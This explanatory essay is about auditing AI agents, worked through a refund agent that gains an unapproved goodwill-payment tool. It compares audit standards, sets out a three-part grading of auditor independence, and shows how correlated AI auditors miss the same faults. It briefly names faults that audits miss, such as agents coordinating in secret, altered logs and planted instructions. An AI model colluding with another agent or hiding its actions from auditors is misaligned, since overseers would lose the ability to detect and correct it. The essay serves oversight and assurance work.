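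A STAR Level 2 auditor could find the second payment tool by comparing the approved interfaces with those the agent can reach. If she relies on a SOC 2 report whose auditor sampled the approval queue, she will miss it too. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would need to select this agent for review and then ask what had changed since January. If the engineer followed the change procedure, there is a form from April, and the auditor may notice that nobody updated the risk assessment. If the engineer didn't follow it, the inventory still lists one payment tool, and an auditor who only reads documents has no reason to suspect a second.

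The logs that Article 12 requires would probably help an investigator trace the 60 payments after a complaint. The article does not require anyone to compare the logged payments with the approvals, so on its own it would probably not reveal the fault.

The best repair also makes the evidence easier to check. Zhao advises operators to route consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control and that verifies approval before an action takes effect. Here, the payment service would reject any payment above $200 that lacked a manager's approval, whichever tool sent it. A third tool added in August would face the same limit if it also paid through this service.

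### Who checks, with what, and on whose records

Even the right comparison is worth little if the person making it wants a clean result or relies on records that the retailer has edited. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that professional codes are too crude here because they treat an auditor as either independent or not. Their protocol, first published in September 2026 and since revised, gives each audit three grades from 0 to 3:

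- Who controls the auditor. An agent or team that reviews itself gets 0, another team in the same reporting line 1, and an outside firm paid by the company 2. An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights, gets 3.
- What the auditor runs on. An AI auditor with the same model, tools and hosting as the agent gets 0. A different version with some shared parts gets 1, and a different vendor's model and tools get 2. A grade of 3 requires a separate route to the data and either no shared AI component or checks by fixed rules that anyone can repeat.
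- Who could have altered the evidence. The agent's own account gets 0 and ordinary logs get 1. Signed logs with checkpoints that an outsider has witnessed get 2. A grade of 3 goes to records that secure hardware ties to the exact software that wrote them, which makes them hard to fabricate in the first place.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, since someone seeking an undeserved clean report has to defeat only one safeguard. Suppose the retailer hires an outside firm, whose AI agent runs on the same model and hosting as the refund agent and reads the retailer's ordinary logs. The audit gets 2 for using an outside firm, 0 for the shared model and hosting, and 1 for the logs, so its overall grade is 0. If an accountant at the firm checks the payments herself, the second grade rises to 3, because she shares no AI components with the refund agent. The overall grade then rises to 1,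 and raising it further would require better records.

Existing rules mostly address the first question. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, regulates impartiality but does not cover shared technology or who could alter the evidence. For high-risk systems, the AI Act provides for assessment by either the company itself or an officially designated body, but it does not cover those two matters either.

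The second question matters more as auditors start to use AI agents themselves. Let p be the chance that each agent misses a given fault, and let ρ measure how far their misses coincide. The chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, this is 1% if the misses are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 10% if they are identical (ρ = 1), in which case the second agent adds nothing. Correlation also limits the benefit of adding more agents, because n equally correlated auditors are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, and auditing agents may be more or less correlated.

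To see what the grades imply, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled audits of an agent that matches invoices with orders and deliveries. In one version, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. That audit finds and reports 5.9% of the missed faults that involve planted instructions or duplicate invoices, but none that involve rewritten logs or secret coordination between the two agents. An outside audit with different models, fixed-rule checks and hardware-backed records finds at least 77.3% of each kind.

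Most of these percentages depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and none of them are measurements. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, which leaves the second agent catching 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. Other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the outside auditor's models are only as diverse as the nine judges.

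The same caution applies to the model's most useful result for a buyer. The model predicts that an internal team with different technology and hardware-backed records finds at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, while an outside firm that runs the company's own model on tamper-evident logs finds as little as 8.9%. Under the less generous assumption about diversity, the internal team's figure drops to 30.6%. It still does better, but the roughly sixfold advantage depends on the more generous assumption and is not an established fact about audits. The detection rates of zero are more reliable because they depend only on the assumption that neither rewritten logs nor secret coordination can be found in records the provider can alter. Nobody has yet tested any of these predictions by planting faults in working agents.

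A high grade would not have exposed the goodwill tool, because even a signed, witnessed and hardware-backed approval log omits payments that never reached the manager. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this kind of gap and give an example from a company that records digital fingerprints of web pages. In 74 cases, its software stopped reading at its maximum of 8,388,608 bytes. Each fingerprint was correct for the part the software had read but could mislead anyone who assumed it covered the whole page.

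They therefore want every important record to carry a declaration of scope stating whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out. For the approval log, an accurate declaration would be "requests made through the refund tool". A bank that read this would know to ask whether refunds could be made any other way.

### The shortage of assessors and access

An assessor has to understand payment systems, agents and audit evidence to ask that question, and few people understand all three. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), reports that assurance firms struggle to find staff with the full range of skills, including machine learning, law, governance and standards. Firms train auditors in-house because practical courses are scarce and expensive. When the roadmap appeared, the quality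 of existing certificates of competence in AI assurance was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

DSIT considered three remedies: certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals, because certifying methods could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the methods harder to update, and there were too few standards to base accreditation on. This order is sensible, but it means that for some years buyers will have to judge assessors largely by asking what they have tested before.

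Progress in the first year was modest. techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes a consortium, chaired by the computing profession's institute BCS, that is meant to professionalise the market. In June 2026, WiredGov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still listed a shortage of qualified people, no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards. Buyers with more resources than a retailer face the same problem. Imperial College London found that skills gaps and unequal access to information also limit the supply of AI assurance in British defence and security.

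Companies often withhold the information that assessors need. DSIT says some do so to protect commercial secrets, while others do not realise how risky their systems are, fear revealing too much, or have never organised the relevant records. It lists what assessors may need, from a model's parameters to records of how the company monitors and changes the system. The monitoring and change records are the ones that matter for the goodwill tool, and a company with poor records may have none to hand over.

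An auditor can do the refund check without seeing the model, the prompt or the customers' names. The auditor can find the 60 payments using the processor's list of amounts, times and transaction numbers, and the matching approvals. A retailer would have a weak case for refusing such a narrow request on grounds of secrecy. Testing whether a customer can talk the agent into misusing the tool requires more access, but a test account and a copy of the system would often be enough.

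### How much evidence a refund agent needs

A small company would waste money by buying every kind of evidence in the table. AIUC, which would profit from more outside assessments, limits its recommendation to uses that an institution considers material or high-risk. The team that runs the agent assesses it first, a separate team then challenges that assessment, and internal audit checks whether the controls are well designed and working. Outside assessors come in when the company lacks the skill, independence or access to do this itself, or when the agent has a lot of authority or affects critical operations, customers or markets.

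AIUC also suggests measures of exposure that make the choice less arbitrary, including the largest payment an agent can make, how fast it can pay and how long the company would take to notice and reverse an error. Suppose a shop gives its agent a separate account and tops it up with $2,000 a week. The agent can't pay out more than that in a week, whatever tools it has. A $20,000 outside test would cost as much as ten weeks of the worst possible losses, so the shop would do better to look through the account every Friday.

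A large retailer's agent might be able to make 100 payments a day of up to $2,000 each. If staff compare the payments with the approvals once a month, the agent could pay out $6 million before anyone noticed. Comparing them daily would reduce that to $200,000. A daily comparison costs very little once someone has written the query, and it uses the processor's list, which is near the top of the ladder of evidence. Better evidence usually costs more, but for this fault one of the cheapest checks is also one of the strongest. It is much more expensive to have skilled attackers test the agent or an outsider vouch for the result.

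Formal schemes also take time, which is hardest on small firms. DSIT cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an older certification scheme for secure computer products. The survey found that many firms did not seek certification because of the cost, and that approval took six months to a year on average. A developer might replace an AI agent's model twice in that time.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose minimum grades of 1 on all three scales for low-risk agents and 2 on all three for high-risk ones. They rightly call these figures provisional. In their own model, the internal team with different technology fails the high-risk minimum because of who employs it, yet it finds more faults in the worst case than an audit that just meets the minimum (51.6% against 45.8%). A buyer would therefore do better to ask for all three grades than to rely on a pass or a fail. Ghanem and Al-Bander also accept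 that better evidence reduces customers' privacy, because it requires more durable records about them, and they advise protecting only the records on which a conclusion depends.

Money lost doesn't capture all the risk of a refund agent. The small shop's $2,000 limit doesn't protect customers whose valid complaints the agent rejects, and each of them may lose too little to pursue the matter. Checking a few dozen refusals by hand each month would reveal more about that problem than any test of the limit.

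The weak point of proportionality is that the company usually classifies its own agent and has a reason to choose "low-risk". The classification can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If an agent could refund $200 in March and gains a tool in April that lets it also send $2,000 in goodwill payments, its risk has changed, even though its name, model and manager's screen are the same. If the company tied the classification to the agent's payment permissions and reviewed it whenever they changed, it would have to look at the new tool before the agent sent any goodwill payments.
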